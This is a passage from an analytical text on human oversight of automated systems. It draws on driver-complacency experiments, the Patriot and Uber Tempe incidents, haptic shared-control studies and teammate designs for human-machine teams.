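Inattention still contributed to the crashes. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 38% glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. An analysis by Tivesten and others found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Expectation and inattention probably reinforce each other, since a driver who trusts the car has less reason to look.

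The 28% is not an estimate for real roads, because the track had no other traffic and some drivers remarked that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers rated their trust in the car only after the event, when someone who had just hit a bag may have used trust to explain it. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the experiments cannot show how many would have crashed without automation. The groups were too small to show whether holding the wheel makes a modest difference. But the experiments show that a driver can be looking at the threat, with hands on the wheel and the right instructions, and still rely on the car to respond.

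This kind of trust builds quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back secretly controlled it. When a hazard suddenly appeared, the car swerved to avoid it, and most of them rightly did not intervene. But in the first moments of a hazard, it can be hard for the driver to tell whether the car is responding correctly or failing to respond.

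### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether to trust it. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

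In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

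The inquiry found that the rules for classifying such missiles were too broad. Engineers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

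The crew acted in time but made the wrong decision. This was in effect an approval step, since people decided whether to fire, but it gave little protection because almost everything they knew came from the system whose output they had to check. Waiting was also risky, unlike stopping a crane, because a crew that hesitated might have died if the symbol had been right.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many more sorties than missiles, false alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate classifier. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it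 would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A soldier who has learned that the computer is right 99.99% of the time could easily overlook how often an alarm is false. The board called for operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

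### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the car's software detected and when.

| Time relative to impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
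| 5.6 s before | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s before | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s before | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s before | It recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s before | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 s before | The operator turns the wheel |
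| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not properly predict that she would cross the car's path. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving.

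The operator therefore received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use it. Her only other warning was the view through the windscreen, but she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Someone watching the road would have had several seconds to respond, but the interface cut that to 0.2 seconds for anyone who relied on the alert.

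The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited contributing factors that included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully the longer it has worked well. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigators of later crashes involving partly automated cars also cited drivers' overreliance on the system.

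A camera that detected when the operator looked away might well have prevented the Tempe crash. Although similar monitoring on Volvo's track got drivers to look at the road, more than a quarter of them still hit the object. A company that only keeps operators' eyes on the road may therefore still have operators who fail to prevent a collision.

### What helps a supervisor

An early warning is the most direct remedy, as the pump in the chemical plant suggests. Bainbridge thought operators needed alarms for any rare event they must notice quickly, and perhaps alarms on the alarms in case the warning system itself failed. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of declining gradually. She also warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps, as the 737 MAX crews found decades later. Drivers take over sooner when the car prompts them to. But a machine can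 prompt them only if it detects a problem, and neither the Patriot computer nor the Volvo test car gave any sign of having done so.

Supervisors might also understand a machine sooner if they could feel what it was doing. Somebody steering by hand knows what they have just told the vehicle to do, whereas a supervisor usually sees only the result. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, proposed letting the supervisor rest a hand on a joystick that moves with the machine's commands. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a simple controller that pushes harder the further it is from its target. If r is the target, y the current position and K a constant, its command is roughly

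u = K(r − y)

and therefore

r = y + u/K

A supervisor who knows only the machine's output, y, can't tell what its target is until the machine approaches it. If the supervisor also knows the control input, u, they can work out the target before the machine gets there. In a simulation that accounted for the controller's delay, adding u reduced the average error in the estimated target from 0.66 to 0.46.

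Gilbert and colleagues then tested the idea on ten people, who watched a cursor and three moving targets and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A human operator stood in for the machine. Participants were right 88.3% of the time with a hand on the moving joystick, 84.7% when they could only see it move and 86.6% when they could neither feel nor see it. Only the difference between feeling and seeing the joystick was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that feeling it is better than an ordinary display. The average delay was about a tenth of a second shorter when participants felt the joystick than when they could neither feel nor see it. That could matter when there is very little time, but recognising a machine's target is only part of recognising that the machine has gone wrong.

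Experience affects when people intervene, but it does not always make them quicker. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored as a result.

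The 11 novices stepped in earliest, but the robot did not cover a significantly larger area after their help than it did alone. People with more experience waited longer, often to see whether the robot would free itself, and got better results. In one tunnel, the robot did best without any help. Novices were about as confident as experts, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. The intermediate group averaged 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help.

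Only five of the participants were experienced. The task was also forgiving, because the researchers set the reference time for intervening at ten seconds after the robot became stuck, and a stuck robot lost time without hurting anyone. An expert's patience helps in that setting because the robot often recovers. Waiting would be dangerous with a garbage bag three seconds away, so an operator who moves from slow machines to fast ones may have to unlearn the habit.

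Practice can prepare people to intervene quickly if it resembles what they will have to do. Drivers, for instance, take over faster the second time than the first. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She thought operators need frequent practice on a highly realistic simulator to develop fast, accurate reactions, which can give them more time to deal with a failure that is quick but not instantaneous.

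The Volvo experiments suggest that such practice may not transfer well. Fifteen minutes before the garbage bag appeared, the 16 drivers in the second experiment had seen their car drift into the next lane. Six of them did not steer back. All 16 had seen that the car could make mistakes, yet five then hit the bag. Perhaps they learned that it could drift, but not that it could fail to detect an obstacle, or perhaps 15 more minutes of faultless driving restored their trust. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because people cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen.

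### Where supervision works well

A supervisor could work well at the reactor if an alarm sounded when the valve was half open. The operator would have perhaps twenty minutes to look at the trend, ring a colleague and start a spare pump. A mistaken first diagnosis would waste a few minutes but wouldn't destroy the plant. Bainbridge was impressed by how well people solve problems when they are not short of time, and a supervisor with this much time can use knowledge that no designer put into the computer.

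Supervision can help in an emergency if the machine keeps doing the part that still works. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. She also cited a comparison in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Taking over everything at the first sign of trouble can therefore be a mistake. A pilot with a failed engine may do better to let the autopilot keep the wings level while reading the checklist, provided that the autopilot doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

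To recognise the failure, the supervisor also needs some evidence that doesn't come through the faulty machine. A robot that has stopped in front of a wall is easy to spot, and its camera shows the wall even if its navigation software is mistaken. The Patriot crew had no comparable view of the Tornado. An independent radar picture from another unit could have given them one, and a reason to use their minute for checking.

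One person could supervise several tunnel robots that stop and ask for help when they are stuck, since waiting for help only delays their exploration. A car that keeps moving may need its supervisor's full attention, and each Volvo driver had only one car to supervise.

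## Shared control: person and machine acting on the same controls

If a person has to pay full attention to a moving car anyway, they might as well keep steering. In haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), a motor turns the steering wheel toward the angle the automation has chosen, while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The driver feels the push and can yield by relaxing or resist by tightening their grip and arm muscles. Some cars on the market have a basic version, a lane-keeping assistant that tugs at the wheel.

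Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compare shared control to two people moving furniture. Each can feel where the other is heading and give way or pull back without speaking. The moving joystick that Gilbert and colleagues tested also let people feel a command, but not change it.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, use the term "shared control" only for a task that person and machine perform together and that either could, under the right conditions, perform alone. A buzzer that warns of a lane departure doesn't count, because the driver still does all the steering.

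### Two springs on one wheel

A simple model treats each side as a spring attached to the wheel. The machine's spring pulls toward its target angle, θ_a, and the person's toward theirs, θ_h. The stiffnesses K_a and K_h are the turning force (torque) that each side applies for every degree between the wheel and its target. The wheel settles at the angle θ where the two torques cancel:

K_a(θ_a − θ) = K_h(θ − θ_h)

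and therefore

θ = (K_a θ_a + K_h θ_h) / (K_a + K_h)

The wheel ends up at an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness.

Suppose a car is on a straight road when a smudge on its camera makes the software aim to turn the wheel 10 degrees to the left. With nobody holding the wheel, it would turn 10 degrees. But the driver is holding it and still aiming for 0. If the machine has a stiffness of 2 and the driver's relaxed arms have a stiffness of 1, the wheel turns to 6.7 degrees. If the driver stiffens to 4, it goes back to 3.3 degrees.

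The relaxed arms remove a third of the error before the driver has noticed anything, because they resist the wheel's movement. This is the main argument for shared control when there is little time to intervene. At a steady speed and small steering angles, a car's sideways drift grows in proportion to the angle and to the square of the time. A car that would leave its lane after 2 seconds with no hands on the wheel would therefore take about 2.4 seconds with relaxed arms, and about 3.5 seconds with arms that were stiff from the start. The driver also saves the time it takes to get their hands back to the wheel.

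Stiffening alone never removes the whole error. To bring the wheel back to straight ahead with a stiffness of 4, the driver has to aim for 5 degrees to the right. That is a deliberate correction, and it takes noticing and deciding like any other. (The model also leaves out the inertia of the wheel and the pull of the tyres toward straight ahead.)

The spring helps when the machine steers the wrong way, but not when it fails to steer. If the software overlooks an object in the lane, its target is 0 degrees, the unsuspecting driver's target is also 0, and the car hits the object. On Volvo's test track, some drivers hit the obstacle with their hands on the wheel, which had given them nothing to resist. A machine that is still holding the lane can also hinder a driver who tries to steer around the object. A driver who aims for 10 degrees with a stiffness of 4 gets only 6.7. To help with such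 failures, shared control has to keep drivers involved enough in the steering to notice them sooner.

### How stiff the machine should be

The driver's arms weaken the machine's steering equally whether it is right or wrong. If only the machine detects a pedestrian stepping out, the same relaxed arms reduce its 10-degree swerve to 6.7 degrees.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, measured this trade-off with 48 people in a driving simulator. Their car travelled at 60 km/h, and pedestrians, deer or other vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead of it. The automation then swerved left. It held the wheel stiffly for 16 drivers and about a third as stiffly for another 16. The remaining 16 could feel and move the wheel, but their steering had no effect during the swerve. After eight obstacles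 that the automation handled as designed, each driver met one failure, in which the automation either did not respond to an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic when the lane was clear.

| Design | Collisions when the machine worked | When it did nothing | When it steered into oncoming traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Shared, stiff machine | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
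| Shared, soft machine | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers spoiled nearly a quarter of the swerves that would have saved them when the machine was soft, and fewer than 5% when it was stiff. However, only one driver in eight could keep the stiff machine from steering into traffic. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance, which fits the spring model, because an idle machine applies no force for the driver's arms to oppose.

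The stiff machine applied 18.46 newton metres of torque per radian of error and the soft one 5.96. If the machine were steering toward a target of 10 degrees, a driver would need about 3.2 newton metres to hold the wheel straight with the stiff machine and 1.0 with the soft one. An adult can easily apply either torque, but the torque needed grows with the angle, and an emergency swerve can require a much larger angle. The participants also had little reason to resist, because the experimenters had told them the automation would always help.

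A machine can therefore be so strong that people try to override it and fail, or so weak that a startled driver cancels its help. Strong assistance has drawbacks in ordinary driving too. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) note that a stiff setting improves driving performance but produces larger opposing torques, and that drivers accept it less readily. Designers usually keep the stiffness constant, but Zwaan and colleagues studied two algorithms that vary it.

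Designers can also vary the machine's authority widely. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches racing skills with adjustable assistance. At level 100, the motor is meant to cancel whatever torque the student applies, so the machine has full authority. At another setting, the student does all the steering.

Choosing the right stiffness is harder during a fault. The machine could soften when its confidence is low, but software that has mistaken a smudge for a bend may still have high confidence. It could instead soften whenever the driver stiffens. In the smudge example, if the driver's stiffness is 4 and the machine's drops from 2 to 1, only 2 degrees of error would remain. But people also stiffen when they are startled, and a tense arm doesn't show whether the driver has seen something or is merely frightened. If there really is a pedestrian ahead, the same rule cuts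 the swerve from 10 degrees to 2.

### Share or trade?

De Winter and Abbink argued about shared control in front of their students for about ten years before they published the debate with Petermeijer. Abbink wants drivers to share control with the car for as long as they remain responsible for what it does, while De Winter wants the driver and the car to trade control instead.

| Point at issue | Abbink, for sharing | De Winter, for trading |
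| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden failures | The driver is already steering and can correct at once | Such failures are rare, and engineers remove their causes after each incident |
| Routine driving | The gains are small, but they are not the main purpose | Machines already keep to the lane better than people, who bring their own errors back in |
| Awareness | The forces tell the driver continuously what the machine is doing | The forces can be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on |
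| Skill | Constant steering should keep skills fresh | Research on learning suggests that physical guidance can hamper it |
| Disagreements | Driver and machine can learn from each other's corrections | Opposing forces annoy people, who then switch the system off |
| Lessons from aviation | Trading works there because pilots are trained and usually have more time | Driving kills so many people that automation has more to gain there |

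On routine driving, the figures support de Winter's view. In one simulator study he cites, drivers strayed from the centre of a narrow road by an average of 7.4 cm with shared control and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which offsets some of the time that keeping a hand on the wheel can gain. Drivers in the same study did not speed up if the guiding force faded at higher speeds.

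Abbink's best evidence on sudden failures is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and others in which the sensors failed just before a bend without alerting the driver. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all of those who had handed over the steering left the road. De Winter doesn't dispute the result but asks how often a complete sensor failure will happen at the worst possible place, to a driver who doesn't know the system's limits.

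To show how much rare failures matter, he applies the collision rates from the one-second experiment to 1,000 emergencies. If the machine steers correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in 1%, the design that disconnects the driver leads to 10 collisions, the stiff shared design to 55 and the soft one to 228. If the machine is wrong a quarter of the time, disconnecting the driver still leads to slightly fewer collisions, with 250 against 254 for the stiff design and 264 for the soft one.

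This calculation wrongly treats false swerves as a percentage of emergencies. In the experiment, the machine swerved into traffic when there was no obstacle in the lane. That fault would occur in ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all of a car's time on the road, so the calculation should use the ratio of false swerves to genuine emergencies. With the same collision rates, the soft shared design does better than disconnection once there are more than about 36 false swerves per 100 genuine emergencies, assuming that every false swerve meets oncoming traffic. Carmakers may well be able to keep false swerves below that rate, but a system that is right in 99% of emergencies could still exceed it. The estimate rests on only eight drivers for each kind of failure.

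Abbink also objects to including emergency braking and emergency steering in the comparison, because they act only when a person no longer could, and nobody relies on them to drive the car. De Winter calls this exclusion a debating trick that removes the strongest counterexample. But the distinction matters here, because a machine that takes over for one second doesn't leave the driver idle for half an hour beforehand. The calculation therefore supports brief automatic interventions more strongly than long stretches of traded control.

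Petermeijer, who judges the debate, thinks the answer depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver gets. On a motorway with clear markings, a car can often alert the driver early, and a driver with plenty of time makes few mistakes, so trading control works well. The Mercedes-Benz system described in the paper drove itself on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds' notice. In a city, nobody can know in advance how much time the driver will have. Petermeijer would have drivers there share control, or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, he expects even shared control to give way to manual driving. He presents these boundaries as hypotheses, and they will move as automation improves.

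He also points to a gap in Abbink's argument. There was little evidence that drivers whose hands are busy keep their attention on the road, and after long use they might hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

### What happens when the automation fails

In the experiment behind *Who's the Boss?*, 11 people drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles per run. Obstacles became visible about four seconds ahead, but two in every ten stayed invisible to the driver, and the automation failed to detect another two. The drivers knew this but not which obstacles were affected. They used three designs: haptic shared control, an autopilot that they could switch off with a button on the wheel (traded control), and a safety system that tried to take over the steering if it predicted a collision.

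| Design | Collisions when both could detect the obstacle | When only the machine could | When only the driver could |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Autopilot with a button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Safety system that takes over | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The failures that matter most for the debate are in the last column, where shared control did no better than the autopilot. Drivers using the autopilot had four seconds to respond and had been warned that the machine would fail at one obstacle in five, and they nearly always pressed the button in time. They began to swerve later, on average 8.3 metres before the obstacle compared with 9.7 metres with shared control, a difference of about 0.14 seconds. They also swung wider. That could matter in a wider vehicle or a narrower lane, but it didn't lead to more collisions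 in this experiment.

In the 19 collisions that occurred with the safety system on, drivers who could not see the obstacle resisted the automation by holding on to the wheel as it steered to avoid a crash. Sharing control also led to collisions with obstacles that both driver and automation could detect. Together they hit 9 of 594 of these, although drivers steering alone hit none of the obstacles they could see, and neither did the automation by itself.

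*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator on a two-lane country road. The car kept to 50 km/h while they overtook slower traffic, and they could steer but not brake. Once in every automated run, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning. In the traded-control version, even a light torque from the driver switched the automation off, and it returned gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

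| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
| --- | --- |
| Response time | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Strongest torque the driver applied | 0.57 standard deviations lower |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 standard deviations longer |
| Opposing torques between driver and machine | No clear difference |

The time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept the same speed and course, so a longer time means a less dangerous encounter. The gain in time to collision was much smaller than the gain in response time, partly, perhaps, because of how the researchers timed the responses. They recorded a response under shared control when the driver's torque began to oppose the machine's, and under traded control when authority passed to the driver. Arms that stay still while the wheel turns can register as opposing torque,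 so some of the difference in response time may come from where the drivers' hands were and how firmly they held the wheel. Such resistance would still be useful in an emergency, but it wouldn't show that shared control makes people notice failures sooner.

George and colleagues also kept the traded version deliberately basic, with no take-over requests, although a silent failure would not have triggered one anyway. They regard the results as preliminary because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university. Drivers gave higher ratings for "sufficient control" after runs in which they had responded later, which is a reason for caution when judging a design by its users' ratings.

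When time is very short, shared control may also help people who would otherwise steer alone. In an experiment by Mulder and Abbink, described in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), drivers with 1.4 seconds before contact hit the obstacle in 15.2% of cases with shared control and 21.2% when steering by themselves. This doesn't show whether sharing control is better than trading it, because nobody in that comparison had handed over the steering.

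The experiments favour shared control when the machine steers the wrong way, though they measured different things. Its benefit is less certain when the machine misses an obstacle and the driver has several seconds to act. Shared control helped Flemisch's drivers a great deal at the bend, where the automation stopped steering, but it did not reduce collisions in *Who's the Boss?*. Flemisch's drivers had no reason to expect a failure, whereas the other drivers were waiting for one. People rarely expect a failure on a real road, so Flemisch's result may be more relevant to real driving, but a study that surprised drivers with both kinds of failure and varied the time available would be more convincing.

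People's preferences matter too, because a system can't protect drivers who switch it off. On a test track, Petermeijer and others had a car steer uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation went off, while with shared control they steered further away against some resistance and the automation stayed on. They preferred shared control.

### Where there is nothing to hold

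Shared control keeps a person fully occupied. Abbink accepts that drivers who share control can't let go of the wheel to do something else, though he adds that they shouldn't with today's traded-control systems either. An operator who shares control of one crane with an automated system can't watch three others, so a company that automates so that one person can look after many machines loses that saving in labor.

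Shared control also requires a task slow enough for people to follow. Some military aircraft are so unstable that a computer must correct them faster than any pilot could, and they can't fly if the computer fails. De Winter and colleagues don't count this as shared control, because the pilot could never do the computer's part. A pilot also couldn't limit the computer's errors at that speed.

Finally, the two sides need a control with intermediate positions, such as a wheel, a lever or a pedal. A computer can also blend the signals from a person's joystick with its own, without a shared physical control, though the person may then not feel what the machine is doing. In either case, the average in the spring model has to be a possible action, such as a steering angle of 5 degrees when one side wants 0 and the other wants 10. There is no such midpoint between deleting a customer database and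 keeping it, and an AI agent's command to delete may also finish before anyone could push back. A designer could make the agent delete records in small batches and give the user a dial to slow it down, but the user could not feel through the dial that the agent had opened the wrong database.

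## Teammate designs: dividing the work between peers

An AI agent that is about to delete a database can first message the user with the database's name, giving them a chance to object. Teammate designs depend on such messages because neither partner can directly control what the other does.

### What peers need from each other

In a hypothetical sea rescue, software holds a helicopter steady above a boat while a winch operator at the open door lowers a rescuer on a cable. The software has no view of the deck, and the operator has no flight controls. Their jobs are separate but interdependent, because if the helicopter moves a metre to the right, so does the rescuer.

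Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, list four requirements for this kind of work. The partners need a basic compact, a commitment to pursue the shared goal and keep the cooperation from breaking down. They must be predictable to each other, so that the operator knows how the helicopter will move after a gust. They must be able to redirect each other, so that a call from the operator changes where the helicopter hovers. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, such as which side the boat's mast is on. Common ground goes out of date as the boat turns, so the partners have to keep renewing it, which takes time and attention.

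Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start with interdependence rather than with which jobs to give the machine. For each step, the designer works out who could do it, who could help, and what the helper would have to see, predict or be able to change. Help can be necessary or merely useful. For instance, the software can hover without a message about the mast, so a designer who provides only for necessary messages would leave it out.

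A machine also needs some independence to be a teammate. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe a teammate as able to observe its surroundings, make decisions toward its goal and learn from the results. They wrote in 2025 that this was more than current systems could do.

Existing specifications cover some of these needs better than others. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* from 14 sources, including standards, technical reports and research papers. Thirty-five concern showing the person the system's state, but only five concern telling the robot about the person. Experts they interviewed wanted robots to know more about their partners' priorities, condition and behaviour. In the helicopter, software without that information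 would treat an operator's silence the same way whether the operator saw no danger or had a failed headset.

### A failure with no time for discussion

Suppose the helicopter's position sensor develops an error. The aircraft drifts right at 1.5 metres a second while its software calculates that it is stationary. The rescuer is hanging nine metres from the mast and will hit it in six seconds, and only the operator can see this happening.

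| Step | If they discuss it | If they have agreed on a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator notices the drift | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| The operator realises where it leads | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| The operator speaks | 1.5 s, to describe the problem | 0.5 s, to call "left" |
| The software asks whether to climb or move left | 2.0 s | Not needed |
| The operator answers | 1.5 s | Not needed |
| The helicopter stops drifting | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
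| **Total** | **9.0 s** | **4.5 s** |

The rescuer needs four seconds in either case to notice the drift, understand it and stop the aircraft. That leaves two seconds for a discussion that takes five. The software's question is reasonable and would be good teamwork in calmer conditions, but here it uses up a third of the rescuer's intervention window.

The one-word call works only if roles and limits are set before the flight. Mavridou and colleagues argue that a specification should make clear who stabilises the system during a failure, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. In the helicopter, the software could stabilise by moving left as soon as it receives the call, even though its own sensor shows no drift, and check the sensor afterwards. The operator would then decide whether to continue the rescue. The movement would also need a limit, say five metres, in case the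 operator has misjudged the situation or there is another obstacle on the left.

The agreement also has to cover what the operator does with the winch. Letting out cable to put the rescuer on the deck and moving the helicopter left are each sensible, but doing both at once could drag the rescuer across the boat. Neogi and colleagues describe STPA-Teaming, a method developed at MIT for finding dangerous combinations of this kind in a design. Analysts look for gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority, and for problems when one controller passes authority to another. The MIT researchers also examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems, some in service and some not yet in service. Those not yet in service tended to involve more complex collaboration, although the sample was not necessarily representative.

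Unprompted messages can also gain time. If the software reported that its position signal was getting weaker, the operator would be watching for drift and might notice it a second sooner. If the operator mentioned the mast during the approach, the software could hover three metres farther away, which would lengthen the window by two seconds. One requirement in Mavridou and colleagues' collection, from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, is that early warnings of an automation failure should take account of how long the user needs to adjust, which in effect means that the designer should compare T_H with W.

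### Deciding before the mission

Prior agreements like these let people exercise some of their control when there is no hurry. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) distinguishes five ways people can control military robots and AI.

| Pattern | When people exercise control | What it demands of them |
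| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time control | During the action | Knowing what is happening now |
| Distributed real-time control | During the action, as a group | Putting together what each person knows |
| Prior control | Beforehand, through precise instructions | Foreseeing the situations the machine will meet |
| Goal-based control | Beforehand, through a goal | Foreseeing those situations and how the machine will pursue the goal in them |
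| Human-machine teaming | Before and during the action, as needed | Having good reason to trust the team |

Prior control has been proposed for events too fast for anyone to intervene in, such as cyber operations at machine speed or defence against hypersonic missiles. The person has to predict well rather than react quickly. In one example, somebody plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings, but the drone then comes across a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions. A fast response would not have helped, because the mistake was in the planning.

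Limiting how far ahead a person must look can make prediction easier. The Harpy, a weapon that attacks a specified type of radar without further approval, circles in search of one for no more than two hours. Its user has to foresee only what might happen in that time. Its designers also did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities.

The helicopter's agreed call combines prior and real-time control. The partners decide beforehand what "left" will mean, and the operator decides during the rescue when to say it. They have to anticipate that the aircraft might need to move quickly to one side, but not the specific sensor fault. The agreement is therefore useful even for faults nobody thought of, as long as moving left is a suitable response.

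Van Diggelen and colleagues see full teaming as a future goal and call control through teaming "not yet feasible". Their example is a house search in which two robots scout ahead and alert two soldiers to a hidden compartment and a hidden person. The soldiers can leave the robots alone for periods but must stay ready to join in. AI has since advanced, and conversation may no longer be the main obstacle. But they also require justified trust, which grows gradually as partners work together, and fluent conversation does not necessarily establish it.

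They advise designers to choose a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a fast pace. High risk and an unpredictable setting favour simpler patterns, so their criteria conflict when a failure is fast, dangerous and unforeseen.

### Control as joint work

Tsamados and colleagues are more optimistic about teaming. They object that a supervisor has only negative control, which means correcting the machine when something goes wrong. They want people to have positive control as well, by contributing to the machine's behaviour throughout the task. The person and the machine would then produce control together, which the researchers call collaborative agency.

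Tsamados and colleagues base their case for teammate designs largely on the properties of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. These models process information too quickly for a person to check it all. They are poor at detecting their own limits, and their behaviour varies so much that a supervisor may not know what counts as abnormal. Yet they depend heavily on people to give them instructions and check their answers. Since users are already so involved, the researchers think it makes more sense to design for cooperation than to treat people as onlookers who occasionally step in.

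They set out four requirements for control through teaming. Two, a shared understanding of the task and good communication, resemble what Klein and colleagues ask for. The other two are commitments, which bind a partner to a course of action for a while, and conventions, which partners build by working together.

Commitments and conventions could both help in the helicopter. If the software has committed to holding the helicopter in place for two minutes, the operator can treat any drift as a sign of trouble without wondering whether it is intentional. The one-word call is a convention, and Tsamados and colleagues expect conventions to shorten communication and make interventions more timely. Working on the task may also protect people from the out-of-the-loop problem.

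The argument for teaming is weaker for failures that last a few seconds. A person can't follow a machine's decisions any faster as a teammate than as a supervisor, so the speed of foundation models is a problem in both roles. Partners also need time to agree on the changing division of tasks that Tsamados and colleagues describe. With six seconds left, they have to keep the roles they already have, and teaming helps mostly through what they learned and agreed on earlier.

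Teaming can help more when people have a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did before shooting down the British Tornado. If the software had flagged that its classification was uncertain, perhaps by noting that the track could also be an aircraft returning to base, the crew might have had a reason to wait. But the software would have needed to recognise that uncertainty, which Tsamados and colleagues identify as a weakness of current AI.

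They acknowledge that their proposal lacks real-world tests. A review they cite of 76 experiments on human-machine teams found that researchers had mainly used laboratory simulations and games. They analyse no failure that unfolds within seconds. They also accept that supervision could become the main approach again if AI developers turn to more predictable systems.

### Tool or teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools that leave people in control, not teammates. He thinks the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human colleagues and neglect what computers do better, such as showing a lot of information at once or letting users preview and undo an action. He does not oppose automation. A digital camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure by itself while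 the photographer sees the result on the screen and decides when to take the picture.

A tool might well be better for the drifting helicopter. Instead of speaking to the software, the operator could push a small lever by the door that moves the aircraft sideways within limits. Some rescue helicopters have such a control. Pushing the lever takes about as long as a one-word call and works in a noisy cabin without speech recognition. The operator can also easily push a little harder if the helicopter doesn't move far enough.

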